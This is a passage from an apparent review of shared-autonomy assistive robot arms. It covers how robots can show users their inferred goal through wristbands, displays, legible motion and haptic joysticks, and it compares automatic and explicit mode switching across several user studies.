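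If the shelves are now at (1, 1) and (1, −1), one step straight ahead takes the robot to a point midway between them, at a squared distance of 1 from each. A step toward the right shelf would have left a squared distance of only 0.17. C is now about 0.83, more than eight times as high as before. With a threshold of 0.5, the band would stay quiet on the way and go off when the shelves were a little under two steps ahead, when the user's answer starts to be worth an interruption.

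C also falls as the robot becomes surer of one shelf:

| Shelves at | Belief in the upper shelf | C(s) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, ±1) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| (1, ±1) | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| (1, ±1) | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| (1, ±1) | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The last row shows a weakness in the rule. If the robot assigns the upper shelf a probability of 0.99 but the user wants the lower one, the next step is about as bad as it can be for the user, yet C is close to zero because the formula weights that loss by 0.01. The wristband therefore signals when the robot is unsure, but not when it is confident and wrong. The user can notice a confident mistake only by looking at the picture.

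The robot chooses the pattern by working out which question would give it the most information about the user's goal. With one shelf above and one below, it would ask for a push up or down, because a push left or right would be equally likely whichever shelf the user wanted. This partly addresses a criticism in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, that displays reveal what the robot intends but give the user no guidance on how to respond. The wristband narrows the response to up or down but leaves the user to decide between them.

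### Ten people and a distracting game

Mullen and colleagues tested the system with ten people from their university, aged 24 on average, who steered a seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick. At the same time, the participants played a game that required them to keep a mouse pointer on a moving target. The game's screen was at right angles to the robot, so they could not watch both at once.

Each person tried four kinds of feedback: the headset alone, the wristband alone, the two together, and an ordinary window on the game screen that displayed the robot's belief in each goal and showed a text alert at critical moments. There were four tasks for each. In the first, the robot had to put a cup on a shelf and considered eight possible goals, one for each combination of upper or lower shelf, front or back, and upright or on its side. In the second, participants had to steer the robot around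 an obstacle. In the third, the robot had to put a bottle of glue on the lower shelf. The fourth was similar, but halfway through the robot lost what it had learned and needed teaching again.

Over all four tasks, the headset alone did not significantly reduce interaction time compared with the window on the screen (p = 0.55) or the wristband (p = 0.93). It helped only in the obstacle task. The researchers had expected people to spend less time steering because they could stop once they saw that the robot had understood. This result counts against the simplest argument for displays, that seeing the robot's guess is enough.

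As the researchers hoped, people who wore the wristband scored significantly higher on the game, with or without the headset, presumably because they could leave the robot alone until it asked for help. With both signals, they also spent less time steering than in any other condition and taught the robot more efficiently. Teaching efficiency is the robot's final belief in the right goal divided by the time spent steering, so it partly repeats the time result. Participants preferred the combination to the alternatives.

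The study had no condition without feedback, so it cannot show how much any of the displays adds to ordinary shared control. The game also favours the wristband, because an interrupting signal helps most when people are looking away. Someone who eats with a robot arm and watches every spoonful might benefit less. The only mistake the researchers staged, the robot's sudden forgetting, left it unsure, which is the case the wristband can detect.

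Several participants disliked wearing the headset for long, and one called it uncomfortable. Mullen and colleagues think this may have lowered the headset's results. The objection matters more for the people these robot arms are meant for than for students in an hour-long experiment, because a person who cannot lift their arms needs someone else to put the headset on, adjust it and take it off.

A headset may not be necessary, however. The window on the screen did about as well as the headset alone, and Mullen and colleagues suggest that a screen combined with a wristband might match their full system if the user can see the screen while steering. Belsare and colleagues used no headset and found that showing the inferred goal on a tablet, or announcing it aloud, made the robot's guess match the user's goal more often.

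Many people with spinal cord injuries have little or no feeling at the wrist, a problem for the wristband that the study could not reveal. They would need to wear the band on the shoulder or neck, or hear a sound instead.

Later research has used a wider range of touch signals. In *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation*, Huang, Aseeri and colleagues (2026) gave wristbands that squeeze with air pressure or vibrate to people steering a simulated robot. The bands use abstract patterns to signal the robot's state, rather than imitating contact at its fingers, and the researchers divide these signals into "confirmations" and "exceptions". Mullen and colleagues' band gives only something like exceptions. A confirmation, such as one short buzz when the robot's estimated probability for a goal passes 0.9, could tell a user who is looking away that they may let go. If the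 user could also feel which goal the buzz meant, it would draw attention to a confident mistake.

### People steer differently once they can see the guess

Displaying the inferred goal changes what the user knows, and therefore how they move the joystick. The robot infers the goal from those movements using the Boltzmann model, which describes a person steering toward a goal without knowing what the robot believes. If the robot shows its belief but keeps using this model, it is likely to misread the user's input.

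In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) first showed 25 people online an animated robot arm, seen from above, that had begun to move among three coloured objects. The participants wanted it to reach the green square, and chose between giving it a command and letting it carry on. Each saw five arrangements of the objects twice, once with only the arm's movement to go by and once with the probability the robot assigned to each object being the goal, shown as a percentage. They were significantly more likely to let the robot carry on when they saw the percentages.

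Ten people then did a similar task with a real arm and a gamepad, in three arrangements. The robot used the same controller throughout, and displayed its belief about the user's goal in half of the runs. People steered less when they could see this belief, and strongly preferred seeing it. Each run ended only when the robot had reached the right object, so they didn't steer less because they had given up or settled for the wrong one. The statistical test seems to treat each person's three arrangements as independent evidence, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than a sample of ten people can support.

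Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people who can see the robot's belief let go when it is right and push back when it is wrong. They report tests of how much people steered and how often they let go, but no separate test of pushing back. The claim about pushing back therefore has less support, although it is plausible and the next step depends on it.

That step is a new model of the user. In the old one, a push costs the user whatever distance it adds to the goal (a negative amount if the push brings the arm closer), plus the effort of making it:

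cost = change in distance to g + size of push

In the new one, the robot's displayed belief scales the effort:

cost = change in distance to g + b(g) × size of push

In both, the probability of a push falls exponentially with its cost, as exp(−β × cost), and the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule as before. The change assumes that users who can see that the robot has the right goal gain little by pushing, so effort deters them more, while users who see that it has the wrong goal are willing to make the effort. If a user keeps pushing while the display shows the mug, they probably want a different object.

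Suppose the display shows a probability of 0.90 for the mug and 0.10 for the tissues, β is 1, and the user makes a push of length 1 that brings the arm equally closer to both. Under the old rule, the penalty for the push is the same whichever object the user wants, so the mug's probability stays at 0.90. Under the new rule, the effort penalty is 0.9 if the user wants the mug and 0.1 if the user wants the tissues. The mug's weight becomes 0.90 × e^(−0.9), or 0.366, and the tissues' weight becomes 0.10 × e^(−0.1), or 0.090. Rescaling the weights to add up to one gives the mug a probability of 0.80. A second push of the same kind lowers it to 0.69 and a third to 0.60.

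Displaying the inferred goal lets the robot learn from pushes that used to carry no information. This is useful on a crowded table, where many pushes favour no particular object. It should also let users communicate a change of mind faster, because a push in any direction is now some evidence against the displayed goal.

When the user lets go of the joystick, the robot's belief about the goal stays the same, because both costs are zero without a push. The controller instead adjusts the blending weight α, raising the robot's share of control step by step while the joystick is at rest and lowering it when the user pushes again. A user who sees the right object on the display can therefore let go and let the robot finish.

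### A bet on the user's attention

The new rule works only if the user is reading the display. In the earlier example, the mug and the tissues are 40 centimetres ahead and 10 to either side, so a one-centimetre push toward the mug also brings the hand 0.88 centimetres closer to the tissues. If the robot already gives the mug a probability of 0.90, this push raises it to 0.91 under the old rule but lowers it to 0.82 under the new one. If the user keeps pushing toward the mug, the probability falls toward 0.56 and recovers only when the arm is near enough for the two directions to differ more clearly.

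A user who wants the mug, sees 90 percent beside it and lets go avoids this problem. But a user might keep pushing out of habit, to hurry the arm, or because they are watching the mug instead of the numbers, and then the robot mistakes agreement for disagreement. The cockpit studies found that even trained pilots miss what is on a display in front of them, so this could happen fairly often. The effect is also largest where objects stand close together, which is where the display was supposed to help most. A designer could reduce it by scaling the effort only when there are signs that the user has looked at the display, for example from an eye tracker.

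Hoegerman and colleagues did not see the problem in their final study, or at least not strongly enough to spoil the result. Twelve people used a real robot arm for three kitchen tasks. They fetched salt or pepper, used it on a plate of food and put it back; brought a can of soda to a mug and returned it; and laid a spoon or fork beside the plate. They did each task using the old rule without a display, the old rule with a display, and the new rule with a display. On every task they used significantly fewer inputs with the new rule, and they finished sooner. They also rated it higher for control, helpfulness, predicting their goal and adapting to them.

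This is good evidence that a robot should take its own display into account when it interprets the user. But it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new cost formula. Hoegerman and colleagues present the rising α as part of the same method, and a robot that takes over faster when the user lets go will also need fewer inputs.

### Who has tried these displays

All of these studies had small samples, and most participants were young people at or near a university. None of the researchers specifically recruited people with motor impairments. Differences that reach significance with ten people tend to be large, but a small study can easily miss a moderate effect, so the finding that the headset did not save time is weaker evidence than the positive result for the wristband.

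It is hard to say which way the bias runs. An unnecessary push on a joystick takes a healthy student almost no effort, but each push is work for someone with little strength or a tremor, so knowing when to stop should help them more than the experiments suggest. But the equipment is harder on them, and a person who tires easily may have less attention left for one more thing to look at.

Recruiting the intended users is possible. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), 24 people with impaired upper limbs tried a form of shared control with three input devices, in 81 trials of a realistic everyday task. Nearly all the trials succeeded, and the participants adapted to the system quickly. The participants' abilities differed so much that the researchers relied mainly on what participants told them instead of on statistical comparisons. The study did not test a display of the robot's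 goal. Belsare and colleagues list trials with motor-impaired users among the work still to do.

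## Letting the robot's motion and force reveal its goal

Someone steering a robot arm is already watching the arm and holding the joystick. If the arm's path or a force on the joystick showed which goal the robot had inferred, the user would need no headset or wristband, and nothing would compete with the task for their attention. The signal would also be continuous, so the user could notice a change of goal as it happened, whereas an indicator light helps only if they think to look at it. A pull on the hand also shows which way to steer, unlike a marker on the goal object.

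A robot's ordinary help does not show the user which goal it has inferred. When two objects lie in nearly the same direction, people can barely tell which one the arm is heading for. Hoegerman and colleagues found that people steered more when they saw only the arm's usual motion than when they also saw the robot's estimate of their goal. To make the help itself reveal the goal, some engineers reshape the arm's path, and others make the joystick, the steering wheel or the arm push back.

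### A path that gives the goal away

Anca Dragan and two colleagues formalised legible motion in 2013 as a path that gives an onlooker the best chance of guessing the robot's goal. Earlier methods plan the whole path in advance, which is no use when a person may push the joystick anywhere at any moment. Liu and colleagues instead score one small movement at a time. If g* is the goal the robot has inferred, the score of a robot movement a is

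L(a) = log P(a | g*) − log P(a | closest rival)

P is the Boltzmann model that the robot also uses to interpret the user's pushes. The closest rival is whichever other goal makes the movement most likely. A score of zero means that the movement suits both goals equally well, and a negative score means that it suits the rival better. In the earlier example, a push with probability 0.6 under the mug and 0.4 under the tissues would score log 1.5, or about 0.41. A movement's legibility score is also how far it would shift the robot's own log-odds if the user made it with the joystick.

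The robot also has to get somewhere, so it picks the movement that maximises

λ · L(a) + Q(a)

where Q(a) is minus the distance left to g* after the movement, and λ sets how much clarity counts against progress. With λ at zero, the robot gives ordinary help. The controller tries a fan of directions around the straight line to the goal and takes the best one.

In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, moving straight toward a target revealed almost nothing about which of the two targets was the goal. A dot started at (100, 300) on a screen 800 pixels wide and 600 high, and the targets were at (650, 290) and (680, 310). The targets are two degrees apart as seen from the start, and the straight paths to them are still only about ten pixels apart halfway across. A one-pixel step straight at the first target brings the dot 1 pixel closer to it and 0.9994 pixels closer to the second, so with β =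 1 the score is 0.0006. A one-pixel step angled 30 degrees off that line, away from the second target, brings the dot 0.866 pixels closer to the first and 0.848 pixels closer to the second. Its score is 0.018, almost 30 times as high, but it makes 13 percent less progress toward the first target.

While the targets are far away, the best direction works out to

n₁ + λβ (n₁ − n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are arrows of length 1 toward the inferred goal and its rival. The robot heads for its goal and adds a push directly away from the rival. If β is 1, the dot sets out about 10 degrees to the side of the straight line when λ is 5, and about 19 degrees when λ is 10.

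The user's own steering dilutes this veer, by an amount that depends on how control is divided. In terms of the robot's share, Liu and colleagues' rule is

α = 0.4 + 0.4 × c × p

Here c rises from 0 to 1 as the robot's belief in its goal rises from 0.6 to 1, and p rises from 0 to 1 as the remaining distance shrinks from 800 pixels to 100. With a belief of 0.88, the robot's share is about 0.50 at the start and 0.61 halfway. A user who steers straight at the target therefore sees the dot set off at roughly half the robot's angle. When the robot's belief is lower, its share is smaller and the path bends less, so the size of the bend also gives the user some idea of how confident the robot is.

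### What people could read from the path

Each of the 20 participants did five trials with λ at 0, five at 5 and five at 10, in random order and without knowing about the settings. Halfway through each trial, they said whether the robot had understood them and which goal it had inferred. They also rated the robot from 1 to 10 in separate trials.

| λ | "The robot understood me" | Named the inferred goal correctly | Intuitiveness | Collaboration |
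|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 8.4 | 7.0 |

With legible help, people were almost always right about the robot's goal, even though nobody had explained what a veer meant. By comparison, wheelchair drivers with a headset had to ask what its arrows were for. The average size of users' joystick input also fell by 47 percent.

Naming the goal is the more reliable of the two measures, because counting every "yes" to the first question as a success makes sense only if the robot had inferred the right goal each time. With the targets two degrees apart, a user who steers straight at one gives the robot about as little evidence of the goal as the robot's straight path gives the user.

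Doubling λ from 5 to 10 made no significant difference to either answer or to effort, but it made some people like the robot less. They found its behaviour overly assertive and preferred the milder setting, although its motion was a little less clear. This fits Collier and colleagues' finding that people feel less in control as the angle between their command and the robot's movement grows. A path is legible because it departs from the straight line that the user is probably steering along, so making it clearer also makes the user feel less in control. Liu and colleagues conclude that legibility needs tuning to the task and that more is not always better.

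In the second experiment, 15 people used a game controller to steer a six-jointed arm toward one of two small boxes, 8 centimetres apart on a table. Each did five trials with ordinary help and five with legible help (λ = 1). With legible help, ratings of intuitiveness rose from 5.1 to 8.3 and ratings of collaboration from 5.3 to 8.2. Joystick effort fell by 27 percent, but reaches took 12 percent longer (11.1 seconds against 9.9). The test statistic implies that every participant was slower with legible help.

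Effort here means the average size of the input at each moment. Because each reach now takes longer, the user's total pushing over a whole reach fell by only about 18 percent. That still seems worth an extra second, at least for someone who finds the joystick tiring.

The researchers did not stop the arm midway to ask participants what goal it had inferred, because they thought this unsafe. The direct evidence that people can read the goal therefore comes from the dot on the screen. In the arm study, participants behaved and felt as though they could read it. Liu and colleagues also emphasize a correlation of 0.93 between the two ratings of the arm, which they take to show that understanding the robot drives good collaboration. But the same person gave both ratings right after the same trial, so a general liking for the robot would also produce a high correlation.

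### Where a veer cannot help

Liu and colleagues leave open what happens with many objects, or with objects that lie along the same line of approach. Suppose three cups stand in a row and the robot has inferred that the user wants the middle one. Veering away from the left cup means veering toward the right one, so the formula scores no direction higher than the straight line, which itself scores close to zero. A user who knows the robot's habits might read a straight path as "the middle one", but a new user would not. If one cup stands directly behind another, the arrows n₁ and n₂ are the same, so no initial direction can distinguish the cups.

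A detour also needs empty space beside the object, which a crowded table may not offer. Some users will not tolerate the detour and will steer the arm back toward the straight line. This pushes the arm toward the rival's side, which the robot counts as evidence for the rival, so a detour meant to confirm a correct guess can weaken that guess. The drop in effort suggests that most participants did not resist the detour, but they were only reaching for boxes. The experiments also did not test a confident wrong guess, which legible motion might make harder for the user to ignore.

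*Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022) applies the same idea to the user's input. The robot can infer more about the user's goal from an exaggerated push than from a direct one, just as the user can infer more about the robot's goal when it veers. The robot uses its help to guide people toward exaggerated pushes, so that they learn how it interprets the joystick and need fewer inputs to make their goal clear. This worked better than the alternatives, especially when the robot interpreted inputs in a complex or unintuitive way.

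### Putting the disagreement in the user's hand

Ordinary blending combines the person's input with the machine's in software, after the joystick. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, argue for combining them at the control itself. In haptic shared control ("haptic" means relating to touch), a motor lets the automation push on the same steering wheel or joystick as the person, and the position of that control alone determines what the machine does.

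The motor typically behaves like a spring:

F = K (x_r − x)

where x is the control's position, x_r is the position the automation prefers, and K is the spring's stiffness. Abbink and colleagues call the strength of this connection the level of haptic authority. If K is zero, the person has full manual control. If K is so high that nobody can overpower it, the machine is fully automatic. Designers can choose any value in between and can change it smoothly while the machine is running.

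Haptic shared control arguably removes the problem caused by the robot's hidden belief about the goal. With blending, that belief changes how the arm responds to a given push. With a motorised joystick, it changes the force on the stick instead, so holding the stick fully left always moves the arm left at full speed. If the robot favours the tissues on the right, the user has to press harder to keep the stick there, and they feel this before the arm moves. This holds only while K is low enough for the user to overcome the joystick's force, which is why Abbink and colleagues' first guideline is that the person must always remain in control.

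Much of the evidence comes from steering simulators. Abbink and colleagues cite an experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie in which a motorised wheel improved lane-following by at least 30 percent and reduced visual demand on drivers by about 29 percent. But when drivers had to leave the lane to avoid obstacles in the middle of the path, the automation still steered to stay in it, and drivers with the motorised wheel worked harder and hit more obstacles than drivers without it.

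Abbink's laboratory found a way to ease this conflict. When a hazard appears straight ahead, the wheel loses its stiffness around the straight-ahead position, so the driver can easily turn either way but finds it hard to hold course. Once the driver picks a side, the wheel helps them turn. Drivers in a simulator responded at least a tenth of a second sooner with this help and crashed less. The same scheme could suit a robot arm that has not determined which of two objects the user wants, since the user could feel the uncertainty and resolve it.

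Abbink and colleagues acknowledge limitations of haptic shared control and the research on it. In most experiments, drivers sometimes fought the forces. Researchers had usually compared haptic shared control with manual driving rather than with other kinds of automation. It was also still a hypothesis that people keep better track of an automatic controller when they can feel it.

### Force in teleoperation

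Zhang, Tron and Khurshid (2021), in *Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation*, separated the effects of force feedback from those of automatic collision avoidance. Twelve people flew a simulated drone among 45 tree-like pillars to photograph four targets. For every command, the software found the nearest command that would avoid a collision. The drone followed the user's command in some versions and the safe command in others. In some versions, the hand-held control also pushed the user's hand with a force proportional to the difference between the two commands. Each person flew four times with each version.

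| Version | The drone obeys | Force on the hand | Crashes in 48 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | the user | no | 26 |
| Haptic shared control | the user | yes | 8 |
| Shared autonomy | the safe command | no | 0 |
| Haptic shared autonomy | the safe command | yes | 0 |

Force alone prevented most of the crashes, but people still flew into pillars that the control was pushing them away from. Overriding the user prevented every crash, with or without the force. In the fourth version, which combined the two, users' commands were significantly closer to the safe ones than when the software corrected them silently. Users also ranked this version first on all five criteria, including awareness of the drone's surroundings. Participants knew only that they might feel forces, so this preference did not depend on an explanation.

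The improvement in agreement doesn't necessarily mean that users understood the robot better. A force that pushes the hand toward the safe command will bring the user's command closer to it even if the user understands nothing and merely has a relaxed grip. The force also reflected pillars, which users could often see, whereas an inferred goal is invisible. The only work on conveying inferred goals this way with assistive arms is at an early stage. *Communicating Robot Goals via Haptic Feedback in Manipulation Tasks* (2020) describes a proof of concept in which force feedback shows the user which object the robot has predicted.

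*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* avoids the first difficulty by changing how the arm responds. While the robot is unsure of the goal, the arm moves easily in the direction the robot favours and sluggishly in the opposite one. This difference grows with the robot's confidence, measured as the gap between the two most likely goals. Above a threshold, the arm stops resisting and actively pulls, most strongly when the user steers in the robot's favoured direction. A user with an ordinary gamepad feels no force, but can see whether the arm is sluggish or agile.

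Twelve people, nine of them with backgrounds in robotics, used this arm to grasp stationery from a desk. In some tasks, a sound prompted them to switch goals once or twice on the way. Compared with no help, ordinary shared control did not significantly reduce the disagreement between the user's direction and the robot's, and increased it when users went back and forth between goals. Adding the resistance and pull reduced disagreement significantly and also shortened the tasks. Both effects also appeared with the gamepad, where nothing pushed the user's hand, so people must have been steering differently. Ten of the 12 preferred this version.

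The design has a small mode problem of its own. The difference between the easy and sluggish directions is largest just below the confidence threshold. Just above it, according to the published formula, the pull is equally strong in every direction, and the difference has to build up again from zero. A user crossing the threshold would feel or see the arm change its behaviour without having asked for it. The experiment did not test this moment separately.

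### Does feeling the automation keep people aware of it?

In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) present a debate about haptic shared control that they had held in front of their students for ten years. Abbink defends haptic shared control, de Winter defends traded control, and Petermeijer tries to settle the matter.

Abbink attributes loss of mode awareness to traded control itself, in which the driver hands the car over completely. The driver then learns about the automation through warnings and lights, and has to rebuild an understanding of the situation when it disengages. With haptic shared control, the driver constantly feels through the wheel where the automation is steering, and can correct it without switching it off. Abbink's best example is a simulator experiment in which the automation failed silently just before a curve.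 Drivers with haptic shared control recovered, while all those with traded control left the road.

De Winter replies that the forces can create mode confusion. When the driver stays close to the automation's preferred path or holds the wheel loosely, the forces may be too weak to feel, so the driver cannot tell from the wheel whether the system is on. Volvo's Pilot Assist, a lane-keeping system of this kind, needs status lights and hands-on warnings like any other automation. De Winter adds that the wheel will resist a driver who wants to change lanes while the system is steering to stay in the lane, and that such conflicts will keep happening because no system can predict intentions perfectly.

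The spring formula supports the first objection. F is zero both when the automation agrees with the driver and when it is switched off, so a driver who feels no force from the wheel can't tell which is the case. The driver can find out by loosening their grip and seeing whether the wheel steers on its own. The user of a motorised joystick could do the same. If the stick keeps moving toward the mug, the robot has a goal and can probably finish the reach. This test doesn't work with blending, because an ordinary joystick returns to the centre when the user lets go.

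Drawing on a simulator experiment on emergency steering by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, de Winter estimates how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation acted correctly in 99 percent of them. There would be 10 if the automation took over completely, 55 with strong guidance forces and 228 with weak ones. These figures strongly support automatic emergency steering, but they provide little evidence about mode awareness, because the full takeover in that experiment disconnected the steering wheel and worked whether or not the driver understood what the car was doing.

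Petermeijer thinks the two are assuming different driving environments. On a motorway, automation can ask for a takeover well in advance, so traded control works well. Where the automation may fail at any moment, shared control is better because a driver with hands on the wheel can react faster. In the most complex places, such as a crowded city centre, even shared control is not enough and manual driving is needed. Petermeijer presents this as a hypothesis, and also doubts one of Abbink's main assumptions, that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally involved. There is little evidence for this, and someone who uses such a system for long enough may stop paying attention even with their hands on the wheel.

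The few direct comparisons mostly support Petermeijer's middle position. In *Who's the Boss?* (2020), Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues had 11 people drive a simulated course with ten obstacles per run, two of them invisible to the driver and another two undetected by the automation. The driver could take over by pressing a button, the automation could take over by itself, or the two could share control through a motorised wheel. The button version did worst when the automation missed an obstacle, and the automatic takeover did worst when the driver could not see one. Haptic shared control gave the best results overall, but it led to occasional collisions with obstacles that both the driver and the automation could detect.

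*Transitioning back from SAE-L3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* compared two ways for drivers to resume control. With haptic shared control, drivers kept a larger safety margin ahead and steered more gently than with traded control, but kept a smaller margin to the side. Their subjective ratings did not differ. The haptic guidance seems to have steadied the car but slightly hindered drivers from taking the path they wanted.

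The newest evidence on how these forces feel comes from *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 people drove a simulated car that would hit a motorcyclist unless they intervened. The more the driver's torque conflicted with the automation's, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. Drivers complained about resistance to their steering but liked subtle guidance that matched what they wanted. The researchers treat the results as preliminary because the participants had similar backgrounds. They also deliberately used simple versions of both kinds of control.

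The complaint about resistance counts more against the comfort of haptic shared control than against its usefulness as a signal. The car in this experiment had not inferred that the driver was trying to avoid a motorcyclist, whom the automation had missed. Drivers who felt the wheel resist and concluded that the car was on the wrong course were right. A force that reveals disagreement is unpleasant when it is informative, and a designer who makes it gentler to please users also makes it easier to miss.

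How much of this carries over to a robot arm depends on what the person is doing. Reaching for something on a crowded table has several possible goals, so it is closer to the lane changes and obstacles where drivers fought the wheel than to lane keeping, where the driver and the automation nearly always share one goal. Drivers can also easily overpower a motorised wheel, but a person with weak hands may be unable to hold a joystick against even a modest spring, and may not feel a force gentle enough for them to resist. Tremor or spasms could also mask the force. Many of the people these robots are for steer with muscle signals or a brain implant and have no handle to feel, so the robot can reveal its goal to them only through the way the arm moves.

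## Leaving goals and mode changes to the user

A robot that changes its goal only when the user tells it to makes no hidden guesses about that goal. The user picks the object to fetch or the joystick mode, and the robot keeps that choice until the user changes it. De Winter defends a similar approach in cars, called traded control, in which handovers are explicit.

The best argument for leaving goals and mode changes to the user is that the user has little to remember. Someone using an arm with three joystick modes can predict what it will do if they remember which button they pressed last, while predicting an arm that infers goals would take something close to a running count of their own joystick movements. Mistakes are also easier to correct. Someone who tilts the stick in the wrong mode sees the wrist turn when they wanted the hand to move, presses a button and tries again. When an arm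 that infers goals guesses wrong, the user must steer against it until its estimate changes.

The user may also have a goal that the robot would not consider. In *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*, a study of people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, patients mainly expected the arm to let them do things for themselves, and the tasks that mattered included scratching, wiping away saliva and putting on glasses. If a robot's candidate goals come from an object detector for cups and tissues, they will not include an itch on the left cheek, but a user with plain joystick control can reach it.

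Users can still forget a mode they chose themselves, as the Jaco's daily users found. They can also choose the wrong one by accident. On the joystick that Herlant and colleagues used, one button selected hand movement, another the wrist, and both together the fingers, so anyone who let go of the two buttons at slightly different moments could land in the hand or wrist mode. Others know which mode they are in but not what it does. Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* that their 12 participants had trouble telling apart the two modes that turn the wrist. Explicit control therefore removes indirect mode changes but not mode confusion. The remaining confusion is easier to treat, because the robot has an exact record of its current mode and can display it on a small screen, such as the one Kinova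 was developing in 2016.

### Wheelchairs that wait for an order

Builders of smart wheelchairs faced this choice in the 1990s, because a chair that keeps its usual distance from obstacles cannot get through a doorway and so needs a different driving mode there. On Wheelesley, SENARIO and several other chairs, the driver changes the mode with an extra switch or button. NavChair and Rolland change modes automatically.

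People who need a smart wheelchair often struggle with an ordinary control already, and each added function, including this extra button, makes the control harder to use. A trip from the bedroom to the kitchen may pass through several doorways, and the driver has to press the button before and after each one. A driver who forgets the second press stays in doorway mode and passes closer to the furniture than they expect.

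Automatic switching spares the driver this work, but the driver then has to notice each switch, which even Rolland's experienced driver sometimes failed to do. The early chairs also used the same fixed switching rules for every driver, although someone with a tremor probably needs help at different moments than someone with steady hands who cannot turn their head. Software that learned each driver's needs could fix this, but then the driver could not even look up in the manual when the chair would switch.

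As a compromise, the user can choose the route once and keep steering. *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment* (Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues, 2016) describes a wheelchair whose user picks a path on a map. The chair then pulls gently toward the path, and the user can steer away from it. Users knew where the chair would pull them because they had chosen the path. All five participants, who had cerebral palsy or a brain injury and could not drive a powered wheelchair independently, managed to drive this one.

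### Switching the joystick's mode automatically

With a robot arm, the same question comes up many times in a single task. Herlant and colleagues tried to automate the mode switching while leaving the movement to the user. Their simulated robot was a dot on a flat map. The same two keys moved the dot horizontally in one mode and vertically in the other, and the space bar changed modes.

The researchers measured how long people took to press a key and to change modes. A route-finding algorithm then worked out the quickest way to the goal from every point on the map, starting in each mode. Suppose a key press takes one second, a mode change takes two, and the goal is six steps to the right and four up. The trip takes ten presses and one mode change, or 12 seconds, whichever mode it starts in. Once the dot has moved six steps right, reaching the goal takes 4 seconds from vertical mode and 6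 from horizontal mode, so the software would switch to vertical there.

To test whether people choose the quickest mode on their own, Herlant and colleagues had 15 people switch modes by hand on three maps. The participants were in the quickest mode 93, 73 and 91 percent of the time. The 93 percent is weaker evidence than the other two figures because it comes from the only map without obstacles, where either mode is usually as good as the other.

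Thirteen able-bodied people then compared manual switching with two kinds of help. In one, the software changed the mode when the dot entered a new region, and the user could change it back. In the other, the software corrected the mode after every key press. Participants significantly preferred the help to manual switching. They rated the statement that the robot switched at the right times and places at 5.7 on a scale of 1 to 7.

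Participants did not finish any faster with automatic switching, which makes sense if the software only made the switches they would have made themselves. Nobody had told them which trials included it, and many were visibly startled the first time. One said it "caught me off guard" but had switched exactly when they would have. All but two soon came to strongly prefer it. Over time, participants learned where the switches happened and seemed to adjust their routes to get more help.

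These were indirect mode changes of the sort that surprised pilots, and people got used to them within one session. The conditions were very favourable, because there was only one goal and the software had the correct one. If there were a second object nine steps to the right and four up, a user heading for it would find that after six steps the key that had been moving the dot right moved it up. On a real table, the region where the arm changes modes depends on which object the robot infers the user wants, so the user cannot learn it as a fixed place on the map.

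Herlant and colleagues also suggest a milder form of help. The robot would rank the modes by how likely the user is to need them next, and one button press would switch to the first on the list. If the ranking was wrong, the user would press again. The mode would change only when the user pressed the button, so a wrong guess would require an extra press but wouldn't surprise the user.

*Incrementally Learned Shared Autonomy and Intelligent Mode Switching for Assistive Teleoperation*, a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, describes more recent software called LAMS, which uses a large language model to pick the joystick's mode from a description of the task and learns from the user's corrections. LAMS needs no demonstrations of the task beforehand, and the thesis reports that it substantially reduced the burden of switching by hand. It should cope with far more situations than a map of regions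 can, but a user will find it harder to learn when it switches, especially because each correction may change what it does next.

### Asking the robot for a mode

In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020), the user decides when to switch modes, and the robot picks the next mode so that it can learn what the user wants. The robot also infers the goal and blends in help, so this is not purely explicit control.

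When the user presses a request button, the software simulates a short movement in each direction the user could command and predicts how its belief about the user's goal would change. It multiplies together the probability of the most likely goal, the gap in probability between the two most likely goals, and the sum of the gaps between all pairs of goals. It then adds a term for how quickly the probabilities would keep separating if the movement continued, and selects the mode with the highest total.

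Suppose a mug is on the left and tissues are on the right, at the same height and equally likely to be the goal. Moving the hand up leaves both probabilities at 0.5, so the gaps and the product are zero. If moving left would raise the mug to 0.8 and lower the tissues to 0.2, the product is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.29. The software therefore puts the joystick in the mode that moves the hand left and right, where the user's next push will show which object they want.

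Eight people tried this with a Kinova arm, steering with a two-axis joystick, which needed five modes, or with three switches in a headrest, which needed seven. With the headrest, people pressed significantly fewer buttons when they could ask the robot for a mode. With the joystick, they made fewer mode changes by hand, but the requests cancelled out the saving. Completion times did not differ significantly. People succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with the request button and in 94 of 96 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

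Participants overwhelmingly preferred having the button, but only four of the eight found it user-friendly. Each request took 2 to 2.5 seconds to compute, which probably made it less user-friendly. Participants also often asked for a mode and then switched out of it without moving the arm. Gopinath and Argall suspect that they did not understand how their movements in the chosen mode would help the robot. That seems likely, because the best mode for revealing a goal may not be the best one for reaching it. A user who wanted to lower the hand and got the sideways mode instead would see no reason to stay in it.

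### Controls that change with the scene

Goldau and Frese (2021), in *Learning to Map Degrees of Freedom for Assistive User Control*, go further and redefine what the joystick does. An ordinary mode connects each axis of the stick to one basic movement, such as forward or sideways. They let an axis command any mixture of movements, so that one push can take the gripper diagonally toward a box or in a circle around it. In general,

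robot motion = D × user's input

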